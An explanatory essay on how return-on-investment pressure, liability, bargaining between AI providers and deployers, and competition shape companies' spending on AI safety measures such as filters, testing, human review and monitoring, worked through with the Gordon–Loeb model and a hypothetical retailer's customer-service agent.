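# How return-on-investment pressure shapes which AI safety measures companies adopt

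## What deployers can buy and how they calculate the return

A company that deploys an AI system, such as an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds, has to decide how much to spend on keeping it from doing harm. The company can test the system, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what it can access, have people check its work, or monitor it after launch. All of this costs money that could instead go to a new product, more advertising or a second agent, and finance departments compare these options by their expected return. Some safety measures save the company more than they cost, and some save less. Others would save much more than they cost, but the savings would go to people other than the company that pays for them.

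### Deployers and providers

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or operations, and a provider is a company that develops the AI model and sells access to it. If a bank runs a chat agent on a model from OpenAI, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is its provider. The EU's AI Act defines these terms slightly differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority" for other than private purposes, while a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own agent on a purchased model can therefore be both in law, but economically it is still a deployer because it buys the model and decides what to spend on safety around it.

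Providers do part of the safety work before a deployer sees the model, and they have a commercial reason to. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), deployers bear costs when a model is unsafe, so a provider can charge them more for a safer one. But only the deployer knows the rules of its own business, such as a shop's refund policy, and which requests its agent should handle. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. In tests, a checking model that had only a general description of the agent caught 92.6% of outright attacks but just 57.3% of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. After the team gave the checker a list of permitted requests and revised the list, the second figure rose to 93.5%.

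### What the measures cost

A safety measure is anything a deployer pays for to make harm from its AI system less likely or less severe. The invoice shows the measure's price but not its other drawbacks, which may include delays, lost functions, and false alarms, in which the measure stops something harmless.

Evaluation means testing a system for errors, bias or misuse, before launch or on the deployer's own data. It mostly takes expert time, and it delays the launch. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, such as determining whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Every audit needed a correct answer for comparison. The team used half the audits to choose a rule for sending doubtful answers to a person, and the other half to check whether the rule worked on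 them too. Only 46% of the rules chosen without a margin for error passed the check, compared with 95% of those chosen with one. A deployer that later changes the model or its tools has to repeat the tests.

Filters are the most common example of a safeguard, a safety measure that acts while the system runs. A filter reads each request before the agent does, or each answer before the customer does, and passes or blocks it. The computing costs very little. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) puts it at $0.17 per million requests for the simplest classifier and about $14 for a small language model. Delay is the tighter constraint. At Uber, the filter has to finish before the agent can start, and the answer goes through a second check, so the team wanted 90% of checks to take under 100 milliseconds. That limit ruled out models on other companies' servers and settled the choice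 between two models that Uber could run itself. One typically took 95 milliseconds and let through 15% of a set of test attacks, while the other took 150 milliseconds and let through 7%. Uber deployed the faster one, which also blocked slightly fewer legitimate requests. The choice is defensible, but the limit on delay helped determine how many attacks get through.

False alarms can cost even more. The smallest model in Uber's comparison blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests, and an untuned filter in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) blocked 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions that contained alarming words. In production, Uber's filter blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests. Even at 1%, a company with a million legitimate requests a year would block 10,000 of them. If each blocked request led to a call to a human agent, at an assumed $5 a call, the calls would cost $50,000,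 compared with $14 for computing.

Access limits restrict which records an agent can open and which actions it can take. They cost little to run, and nearly all of their downside is that the agent can do less. An agent that cannot issue refunds will never issue a fraudulent one, but the company must still pay a clerk to handle refunds, an expense it bought the agent to avoid.

Human review brings those wages back in the open. Chatrath and colleagues write the operating cost per case as

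cost of running the agent + (cost of one review × share of cases reviewed).

The share of cases sent to a person depends on how reliable the company wants the agent and reviewers to be together. At a target of 76% correct, most of the systems that qualified sent between 21% and 68% of cases to a person. At 85%, every system sent more than 90%. These figures assume that reviewers get nine cases in ten right, which the team did not measure. The tested models also have successors already, so the percentages will become outdated sooner than the formula. Review costs also depend on how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its mistakes. Two agents that were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own needed review in 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, because the second agent's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. With 100,000 cases a year and an assumed $4 a review, the difference is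 $38,400 a year.

The formula also leaves out what happens to the reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue": people who have to approve one step after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recounts a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing its silent defects. Still, 74% of the 86 deployed systems covered in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) relied mainly on humans to judge the agent's work.

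Monitoring means watching a system after launch for errors, misuse and declining performance. Logging is cheap, but Pal and colleagues point out that a log shows how often a filter blocks, not how often it is wrong. To measure the error rate, someone has to judge samples of the traffic one by one, and keep doing so as the product and its attackers change.

It is not always clear who inside a company pays for these measures. A security team may buy the filter while customer service pays the reviewers and the product team accepts the delay. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. In companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, the chief information security officer is accountable for AI governance in only 7% of cases and a chief AI officer in 22%. Across companies of all sizes, 14–19%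 have no single accountable executive. These figures describe accountability rather than budgets, but a safety measure that no one is accountable for is unlikely to have a strong advocate when budgets are set. Where the security team pays, it has little money to spare. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that the same two firms found security spending up only 5%. About seven in ten security chiefs named AI as their first priority for new money, but this includes using AI to automate security work as well as protecting the company's own AI systems.

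### Return on investment and expected loss

Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from an expense minus its cost, divided by its cost. A company that pays $100,000 for an AI agent and saves $150,000 in wages over a year has an ROI of 50%. The payback period is the time until the gains equal the cost, which is eight months in this example. A hurdle rate is the minimum return a company requires to approve an expense. This agent would meet a hurdle rate of 20%.

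For a safety measure the gain is a loss that does not occur, so the calculation starts from the expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. The Association for Financial Professionals, in *Calculating Your Return on Security Investments*, gives the usual form:

ROI = (expected annual loss × fraction prevented − cost) / cost.

TechTarget's *How to calculate cybersecurity ROI for CEOs and boards* describes a company that expects to lose $500,000 a year to fraudulent emails and is offered an $80,000 tool that, according to its vendor, stops 99% of them. At that rate the return is 519%, but it falls to zero if the tool stops only 16%. The case for buying the tool therefore depends on a percentage that the buyer has to either accept from the vendor or find out by testing.

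### The $250,000 package

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that sometimes quotes the wrong terms, sends one customer's details to another, or pays refunds to fraudsters. These errors cause an expected loss of $800,000 a year across everyone affected. A safety package of testing, filtering, review and monitoring costs $250,000 a year, including the cost of false alarms and delays, and cuts the expected loss to $300,000. The package therefore saves society $500,000 a year, twice what it costs.

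The retailer, however, bears only part of the loss, and the rest falls on other firms and on customers who were given the wrong terms or had their addresses leaked. The share borne is the fraction of the expected loss that falls on the deployer. Suppose it is 40% for every kind of loss. The retailer then gains 40% of $500,000, or $200,000, from a package that costs $250,000, so it doesn't buy the package. That leaves the retailer $50,000 better off, and everyone else $300,000 worse off, than if it had.

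The package pays for the deployer when

share borne × (expected loss before − expected loss after) > cost.

Here that means a share above 250,000 / 500,000, or 50%.

| Share borne | Loss the deployer avoids | Gain after cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200,000 | −$50,000 | −20% |
| 50% | $250,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 60% | $300,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| 100% | $500,000 | $250,000 | 100% |

A hurdle rate raises the threshold. If the retailer requires a 20% return on every expense, it buys only when the share is at least 60%. The example also assumes that the retailer buys the whole package or nothing, but a real deployer might do better with a smaller package.

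### Why avoided losses are hard to budget

The $500,000 saving is hard to see in a budget. Saved wages show up in the payroll and new revenue in the sales figures, but an incident that never happened leaves no entry anywhere. Lawrence Gordon, an accounting professor at the University of Maryland, calls security a cost-saving project rather than a revenue-generating one, as Palin reports in *Maryland Professors Weigh Up Cyber Risks*. *Helping CERTs assessing the cost of (lack of) security*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the same reason for why organisations struggle to measure what their security work achieves. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) summarises further obstacles listed by Gordon and two colleagues: companies can barely estimate the probability of an attack, they struggle especially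 to estimate catastrophic losses, and the finance chief often controls the budget while the security chief carries the responsibility.

The problem is worse when losses come from rare, large incidents than from frequent, small ones. The retailer's $800,000 might consist of 40,000 wrong refunds at $20 each. If the package cuts them to 15,000, anyone who samples the refunds will notice within weeks. The $800,000 might instead be a 4% yearly chance of a $20 million data leak, which the package reduces to 1.5%. The expected saving is the same, but the retailer has about a 66% chance of going ten years without a leak if it doesn't buy the package, and 86% if it does. No leak is the most likely outcome either way, so a finance chief who sees none in a decade has little evidence that the package worked.

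### Four reasons for skipping a measure

Outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped the package for a good reason or a bad one. An incident report may establish that a measure was missing, but the absence alone doesn't show why, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The measure may not be worth its cost to anyone. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2024), the marginal cost of reducing a risk should not exceed the marginal benefit. If the package cut the retailer's expected loss only to $600,000, it would save $200,000 but cost $250,000, and even a company that bore the entire loss should decline it. Nobody can call a missing measure a failure without both tests of what safeguards cost and prevent and data on how large the losses are.

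A measure can also be worth its cost while the loss it would prevent falls on others, as with the retailer at 40%. Economists call harm to people outside the decision an externality. The AI Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, notes that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this externality as the field's defining market failure, with firms keeping the gains from agents they have not verified while society carries the risk. Economic models can show what follows if this is right, but testing it requires records of who paid after real failures, and evidence of whether companies buy more safety once a law, a contract or an insurer raises their share of the loss.

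A third company would gain from the package but cannot demonstrate it, because its losses are rare and large. Making it bear a larger share of those losses helps less than one would hope, because it still would not know how large they are. Surveys of what companies measure are useful here, as are experiments that hold the risk constant and vary only the quality of the information given to decision-makers.

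Finally, companies may favor measures that pay back quickly. A retailer that bears 55% of the loss would earn 10% on the package, so it would refuse if it required a 20% return. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's result may refuse even a better offer if the saving is likely to come later. The pressure is greater when the AI itself has not yet made money. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit. Gary Brickhouse, security chief at GuidePoint Security, said in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) that some executives want to see what return the tools deliver before they fund more protection. Chris Schueler, who heads the security firm Cyderes, said in *'Not One' CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure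 AI* (Alspach, 2026) that no security chief he had asked in three months had received extra money to secure AI. Both men's companies sell security services, so these are anecdotes from interested parties. Budget surveys would be better evidence, as would experiments that vary the deadline or the bonus while keeping the risk the same.

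## Models of a single company's spending

Most companies can adjust how much they spend, unlike the retailer offered the $250,000 package. They can test fewer cases, send fewer answers to a reviewer, or buy the filter and skip the monitoring. Economists who study computer security have a standard model for choosing the amount, and with small changes it also describes a company that bears only part of the loss its AI system causes.

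### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. They use four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs.
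- z is the money the company spends on extra security.
- S(z,v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Without extra spending the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z,v)L, so the net benefit is

[v − S(z,v)]L − z.

The company should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. It should stop at the amount z* where the two are equal, which gives the first-order condition

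−S_z(z*,v)L = 1.

Here S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending. It is negative, hence the minus sign. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best budget is zero.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the breach probability, S. Information that nobody can breach stays safe at any budget. A company that spends nothing keeps its original vulnerability. Each further dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before, and the probability approaches zero without reaching it. Most of their results depend on these diminishing returns, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) justifies on the grounds that rational managers buy the most productive measures first.

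Many functions meet the three assumptions, and Gordon and Loeb work with two classes:

- Class I: S(z,v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Class II: S(z,v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

The constants α and β measure how productive the spending is. In class I the best budget, where it is above zero, is

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α,

which rises with vulnerability. In class II it is

z* = ln(1/(−αvL ln v))/(α ln v),

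which first rises and then falls back to zero. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a company should spend nothing if v is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7, because very vulnerable information costs too much to protect. The AI counterpart would be an agent so error-prone that no affordable filter could rescue it. But this result depends on class II, and Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that when v = 1 the class II probability stays at 1 however much the company spends. Willemson doubts that any real threat behaves like that.

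### The retailer's best budget

Suppose the retailer can spend any amount z on safety, and that the expected loss to everyone is then

800,000/(1 + z/150,000).

This is a class I function with β = 1. The package is one point on the curve, since spending $250,000 leaves an expected loss of $300,000. A retailer that bears a share s of the loss minimises

s × 800,000/(1 + z/150,000) + z,

and its best budget is 150,000 × (√(5.33s) − 1), or zero where that is negative.

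| Share borne | Best budget for the retailer | Expected loss that remains | Loss the next dollar would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $196,000 | $346,000 | $1.00 |
| 60% | $118,000 | $447,000 | $1.67 |
| 40% | $69,000 | $548,000 | $2.50 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $775,000 | $5.00 |
| 18.75% | $0 | $800,000 | $5.33 |

A retailer that bears all the losses spends about $196,000, less than the price of the package. The last $54,000 of the package would prevent only $46,000 of loss, so it is not worth buying even when everyone's losses are counted. A retailer that bears 40% of the losses spends about $69,000. The next dollar would prevent $2.50 of harm, but only $1 of that harm would fall on the retailer, so it stops there. A retailer that bears less than 18.75% of the losses spends nothing.

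As the company's share of the loss falls, it first cuts the measures that prevent the least harm per dollar. It would often cut human review but keep the filter and the access limits, so an outsider who finds a filter in place can't infer that the company bears most of the loss. A hurdle rate, or minimum required return, also reduces safety spending. If the retailer that bears 40% of the loss requires a 20% return on every dollar, its budget drops from $69,000 to $50,000.

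However, a fixed cost can lead a company to spend nothing on safety instead of adopting partial measures. Gordon and Loeb assume there is no fixed cost, because the company already has some security staff and tools to build on. A company deploying its first agent may have no logging and no test cases with known answers. Suppose the retailer must pay $40,000 for these before any other spending has an effect. If it bears 40% of the loss, its gain from the best budget is only $32,000 before this fixed cost, so it spends nothing. Once it bears at least 43% of the loss, its budget jumps from zero to about $117,000.

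Some errors may also remain however much a company spends. Gordon and Loeb allow for this in a variant of their model where spending reduces only part of the risk. A retailer bearing the whole $800,000 loss would spend $150,000 instead of $196,000 if no measure could prevent $200,000 of that loss.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

The model's best-known result is that for both classes of function, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In class I the highest possible fraction is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which equals 25% when β = 1 and rises towards 1/e as β grows. The retailer's $196,000 is 24.6% of $800,000.

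Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds more generally. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved it for all log-convex functions, which include both original classes. A breach probability function is log-convex if each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or by a smaller one.

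The bound follows in a few steps. Write S* for S(z*,v), and let y = z*/(S*L). A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so log S at zero spending is at least as high as the tangent drawn at z*. By the first-order condition, the slope of S at z* is −1/L. Putting this into the equation of the tangent gives

v ≥ S* × e^y.

Therefore z*/(vL) ≤ y × e^(−y), and y × e^(−y) is never larger than 1/e.

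Without log-convexity the bound can fail. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* uses the function v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of removing the threat completely. The highest fraction worth spending is then ((k−1)/k)^(k−1), which approaches 50% as k falls to 2. With a small change to the tail of the curve, these functions meet all three of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. As k falls from 2 to 1, the fraction approaches 100%, which only requires dropping the continuity of the second derivative, a condition Willemson considers unnecessary. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first exceptions, but those depart further from the original model. One replaces steadily diminishing returns with a logistic curve, on which the first dollars achieve little.

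When k is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, and each dollar prevents about as much loss as the one before. Some AI safety measures may work this way. If the retailer has clerks check a random sample of refunds, doubling the sample doubles both the cost and the number of errors they catch. If checking a refund saves more than it costs on average, the retailer should check every refund, even if that costs 80% of the expected loss. If the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes, checking its lowest-confidence refunds first would bring back diminishing returns.

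In 2026 the University of Maryland's Smith School was still presenting 37% as a benchmark for budgets against AI-driven attacks. The figure is at most a ceiling, and it depends on a curve that few people have tried to measure. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model* discusses one empirical comparison, which covered email viruses and tested only the two original classes of curve.

The ceiling also depends on whose losses are counted. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, extend the model to harm that falls on others by adding that harm to the company's own loss. If a retailer bears 40% of an $800,000 expected loss, its own share is $320,000 and its ceiling is 37% of that, or $118,000. The ceiling for society is $294,000. The budget that is best for everyone is $196,000, or 61% of the retailer's own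 expected loss, so a finance chief who applied the rule only to the company's losses would reject it. Companies probably do usually apply the rule this way, since the executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little, if any, weight to harm outside the company.

### Waiting for an incident

In the models so far, the company has to decide immediately. In practice, it can often launch with few safeguards, see what goes wrong and buy more later. Gordon and colleagues return to an example that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn published in 2003. In it, a security chief wants to hire a consulting firm for the rest of the year for $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month.

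Hiring them now costs $1 million and saves an expected $120,000 a month for 12 months, or $1.44 million, for an expected net gain of $440,000. If the company waits a month, it hires them only if the higher figure, $200,000 a month, proves correct. The net gain is then 11 × $200,000 − $1 million, or $1.2 million. The probability of this is one half, so waiting has an expected gain of $600,000, and the option to wait is worth the $160,000 difference. The finance chief is right to refuse the request for now, even though hiring them would pay on average.

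A company that bears only part of the loss has a stronger reason to wait, because others bear the rest of the damage while it waits. If it bore 70% of the losses in this example, it would gain $8,000 by hiring at once and $270,000 by waiting.

Better information reduces the value of waiting. Gordon and colleagues suppose that the company learns from other firms' incidents and can predict with 85% accuracy which figure is true. Its best plan is then to hire the consultants immediately if the prediction is high and wait if it is low. This plan is worth $646,000. Acting on the prediction is better than always waiting once the accuracy exceeds 72%. An evaluation before launch could serve the same purpose for an AI agent. With these numbers, a test with 85% accuracy would be worth up to $46,000.

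The example fits frequent errors, such as wrong refunds, much better than rare ones. If a data leak has a 4% yearly probability, the chance of seeing one in the first month is about 0.3%, so a company that waits learns almost nothing until the damage has happened.

Some companies do seem to wait for a breach before spending more on security. After its 2013 data breach, the US retail chain Target told investors that it would accelerate a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology. Gordon and colleagues did case studies of four major breaches, including Target's, and found that the companies raised security spending immediately afterwards. That agrees with the theory, but spending would also rise if managers had underestimated the risk or needed to reassure customers.

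### Companies too poor to pay

The law can make a company liable for all the harm it causes, but the company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses this with a model of accidents. A party that might cause harm chooses a level of care x, and the best level for society minimises

x + p(x)ℓ,

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and ℓ the harm. If the party's assets y are smaller than ℓ, it can lose only y. Unless it is averse to risk, it therefore minimises x + p(x)y.

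Suppose again that the retailer's only risk is a 4% yearly chance of a $20 million data leak, and that it is legally liable for all of the harm. If it has $8 million in assets, it can lose at most 40% of that amount, so it spends $69,000, the same as if it were liable for only 40% of the harm. If it has less than $3.75 million, it spends nothing. Higher damages would not change its spending in either case.

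A different liability rule might lead companies to spend more. The budgets above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose courts set due care at the best level for society, a budget of $196,000. The retailer with $8 million can spend that and owe nothing, or it can spend $69,000 and expect to pay another $219,000 in damages, so complying is cheaper. In this example, every company with more than $5 million complies, even though a leak would cost four times that amount. Poorer companies ignore the standard and spend what they would under strict liability.

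This advantage requires courts to know how much care is right and to verify that the company took it. It also depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as a deployer's safeguards do. Under strict liability, care is cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy it would have lost the money spent on care anyway. The effect is small for the retailer because bankruptcy is unlikely. Its budget under strict liability rises from $69,000 to about $71,000, still far below due care.

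Limited assets also affect whether a company deploys an agent. With the best safety budget, the agent costs society $543,000 a year in safeguards and remaining harm, so it should run only if it brings in more than that. Under strict liability, the retailer with $8 million in assets counts only $288,000 a year in costs, so it would deploy an agent that brings in $400,000 a year, with weak safeguards.

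A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause could buy liability insurance, but it has little reason to. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 in assets faces a possible liability of $100,000. If it bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers laws that require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Such requirements can lead companies to take more care, but they may also exclude companies with few assets whose activity is worthwhile.

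### How well a security model fits AI errors

Gordon and Loeb developed their model with hackers in mind, but when an AI agent quotes the wrong refund terms, there is usually no attacker involved. Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, applies the model to AI as a tool for attackers and defenders and doesn't discuss mistakes that an AI system makes on its own.

The model arguably fits such mistakes better than it fits hacking. One of its acknowledged limitations is that it ignores how attackers change their strategy when a company improves its defences, whereas ordinary mistakes don't respond to filters meant to catch them. The mathematics doesn't require an attacker either. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) restates the Gordon–Loeb problem as minimising ℓp(x,v) + x, which is Shavell's formula for accidents with vulnerability added. The limitation matters again once fraudsters learn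 to manipulate the agent, because a company that estimates its curve from last year's attacks will then overrate its safeguards.

AI errors are also frequent, while the model describes a single breach. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the analysis carries over to several breaches in one period if the company makes no corrections after each and the breaches don't affect one another. The retailer's v can then stand for the error rate per refund, and L for the damage if every refund were wrong. Frequent errors also make a safeguard's effect easier to measure, because a company with thousands of errors a month can try the safeguard on part of its traffic. But companies do make corrections, and the model undervalues monitoring because it covers only one period, which leaves no later time to act on what monitoring finds.

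Correlated errors are harder to handle. One wrong sentence in an agent's instructions can produce the same error for every customer who asks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original static model to attacks that arrive in clusters, but clustering alone makes no difference to a company that cares only about average losses. An average of 40,000 wrong refunds a year at $20 each costs $800,000, whether the refunds are spread evenly or there is a 4% chance each year of a million at once.

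Clustering makes a difference when the company can't pay for all the errors that occur together. Suppose the wrong refunds are underpayments that the retailer must repay. A retailer with $8 million in assets can cover the steady errors in full, and it spends $196,000 on preventing them. The million errors at once would cost $20 million. The retailer can pay only 40% of that, so under strict liability it spends $69,000 on prevention. The average harm is the same in both cases, but clustering cuts the safety budget by almost two-thirds. Correlated errors are therefore a particular problem for small companies whose agents serve very large numbers of people.

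## Models of competitors and suppliers

A retailer buys its AI model from a provider that has already done some safety training, and its rivals may be buying the same one. The Gordon–Loeb model omits both facts. When they are included, the retailer's best safety budget also depends on how much safety training the provider did, how the two bargain over the fee, and whether anyone can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

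### One provider and several deployers

Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that all answer customers with the same language model. Only the deployers pay for accidents directly, through fines or lost reputation. The parties move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
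2. It bargains with each deployer separately over the access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone foresees the later steps. The provider and a deployer bargain over how to split the deployer's gain from using the model, and the provider's fraction φ measures its bargaining power.

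A deployer's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety data and k the deployer's own. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data help less with a particular business than the deployer's own data do. More data can remove the cost b but not the cost a, and β measures how fast b shrinks. Apart from the constant a, the formula is Gordon and Loeb's class I curve.

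The deployer's best response is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), with k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the profit the deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. In words, the deployer has a target k_m, the point where another unit of data costs as much as it saves. It looks at what the provider has supplied and buys the difference, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target.

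Suppose five retailers share a provider and sell fairly similar products (γ = 0.8, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Let β = 1 and ρ = 0.5. With the baseline model, whose safety counts as one batch of data, accidents would reduce each retailer's profit by $320,000 a year. A batch costs a retailer $800 a year. The target is then √(320,000/800) = 20 batches.

| Provider's batches | Their worth to a retailer | Batches the retailer adds | Total | Retailer's remaining accident cost |
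|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 900 | 30 | 0 | 30 | $10,700 |

The provider's first 400 batches save the retailers money but make their agents no safer, because the retailers cut their own spending by the same amount. A legal minimum of 15 batches would change nothing, because each retailer's target is already 20. A minimum of 25 would make each retailer add five more, and a very strict one might lead them to give up the agent. Raising the share of the loss that the retailers bear would raise the target, though less than proportionally. If the $320,000 became $800,000, the target would rise to about 32 batches.

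### What the provider leaves undone

The provider earns from safety only through the fee. Suppose it can generate data for $100 a batch and charges a flat subscription that captures half of what the retailers gain. Going from the baseline to 100 batches costs it $9,900 and saves the five retailers $36,000, of which it collects $18,000. Expanding to 400 batches would cost another $30,000 and save the retailers another $40,000. The provider and retailers together would be $10,000 better off, but the provider would collect only $20,000 of the savings, so it stops at 100.

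Together, the retailers would be willing to pay for the extra 300 batches, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has made its choice. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider and fund the subsidy by taxing the industry.

In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't reduce safety, because the retailers top up to 20 batches anyway. That changes when one provider serves many deployers. If 20 retailers shared the provider and each still stood to lose $320,000, the provider would supply about 635 batches, worth 25 to each retailer. The retailers would add none, so any batch the provider left out would make every agent less safe.

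A charge per unit of text raises a deployer's cost on every sale, which leaves less for the provider to collect than under a subscription. With five retailers, the provider would supply about 50 batches under such a charge, half as many as under a subscription. Competition among providers lowers the fee without changing anyone's safety spending, at least while deployers find it costly to switch. If the provider and deployers also bargain over the deployers' safety training, shifting part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider likewise changes only the fee.

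### Do competing deployers spend too much?

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A retailer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The retailer gains from this, but the industry doesn't, because those customers only move from one retailer to another. In the example, the retailers top up to 20 batches, while about 10 would maximise the joint profit of the retailers and the provider.

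More competitors don't necessarily make agents safer, however. In a market of fixed size, each additional rival reduces a retailer's sales and therefore the accident costs it can save. If two retailers shared the example's market, each would aim for 25 batches, while ten retailers would each aim for 16.

The comparison also changes once customers' interests count, because the retailers overspend mostly from their shareholders' point of view. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' gains from buying the product to the industry's profit. By that measure, the five retailers should top up to about 18 batches, and they aim for 20. Two deployers never exceed the best level on this measure, and three do so only if their products are close substitutes (γ above 0.78). But the measure omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, which an appendix to the paper adds. If enough safety data could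 eliminate that harm, the five retailers spend too little when they bear less than about 82% of accident costs. At a share of 40%, the best level for welfare is about 28 batches, while the retailers still aim for 20.

Safer agents are cheaper to run, so companies use them more, and every use brings some harm that no amount of data can remove. Where most of the harm is of this kind, taking harm into account may lower the best level of safety training. Reducing use would then help consumers more than additional safety training would.

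The model covers frequent, modest errors, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its smooth curve depends on two assumptions, that accidents grow in proportion to use and that they shrink predictably with data. A single flaw that causes enormous damage at all five retailers on the same day fits neither assumption, and the retailers might be unable to pay for the damage.

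The model also doesn't let any deployer win by launching first. The deployers are identical, and the AI is never good enough for one of them to drive out the rest. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, describes software markets where customers reward the first product to arrive and it is rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". If launching an AI agent first brings a similar advantage, a month of testing has a cost that Tsoy's formula for k* doesn't include, and competition could push safety down.

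### When a weak rule backfires

In Tsoy's model, a weak legal minimum is harmless. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum that applies only to deployers can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

Their simplest version has one provider and one deployer, who agree in advance how to split the revenue. The provider brings the product to a safety level x at a cost of x². The deployer raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)², and the product then earns revenue of y. If they split the revenue equally and no safety rule applies, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a total of 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. The provider has no reason to do less, because the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the revenue they share would fall.

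Suppose the law requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49. The provider can then do nothing and rely on the deployer to comply. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the deployer 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but with this split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so the loss can approach a quarter of the original level. Laufer and colleagues also let the parties negotiate the split after learning of the 0.49 rule. The provider's share then rises to about 88%, the deployer's profit falls to zero, and safety is still 0.49.

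Rules for both parties can do much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, safety doubles and each party's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rules, each party pays the full cost of its own contribution but receives only half of the revenue it creates, so both contribute too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by breaking its promise unless the law held it to it. Companies might therefore welcome a rule that binds their business partner as well as themselves.

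### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to the absence of competition and an explicit bargaining process over fees. These differences are not equally important.

The number of deployers probably isn't decisive. One of Laufer and colleagues' examples has three deployers in separate markets, and the rule lowers safety in two of those markets. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, deployers add enough safety to reach a fixed target even when their products barely compete.

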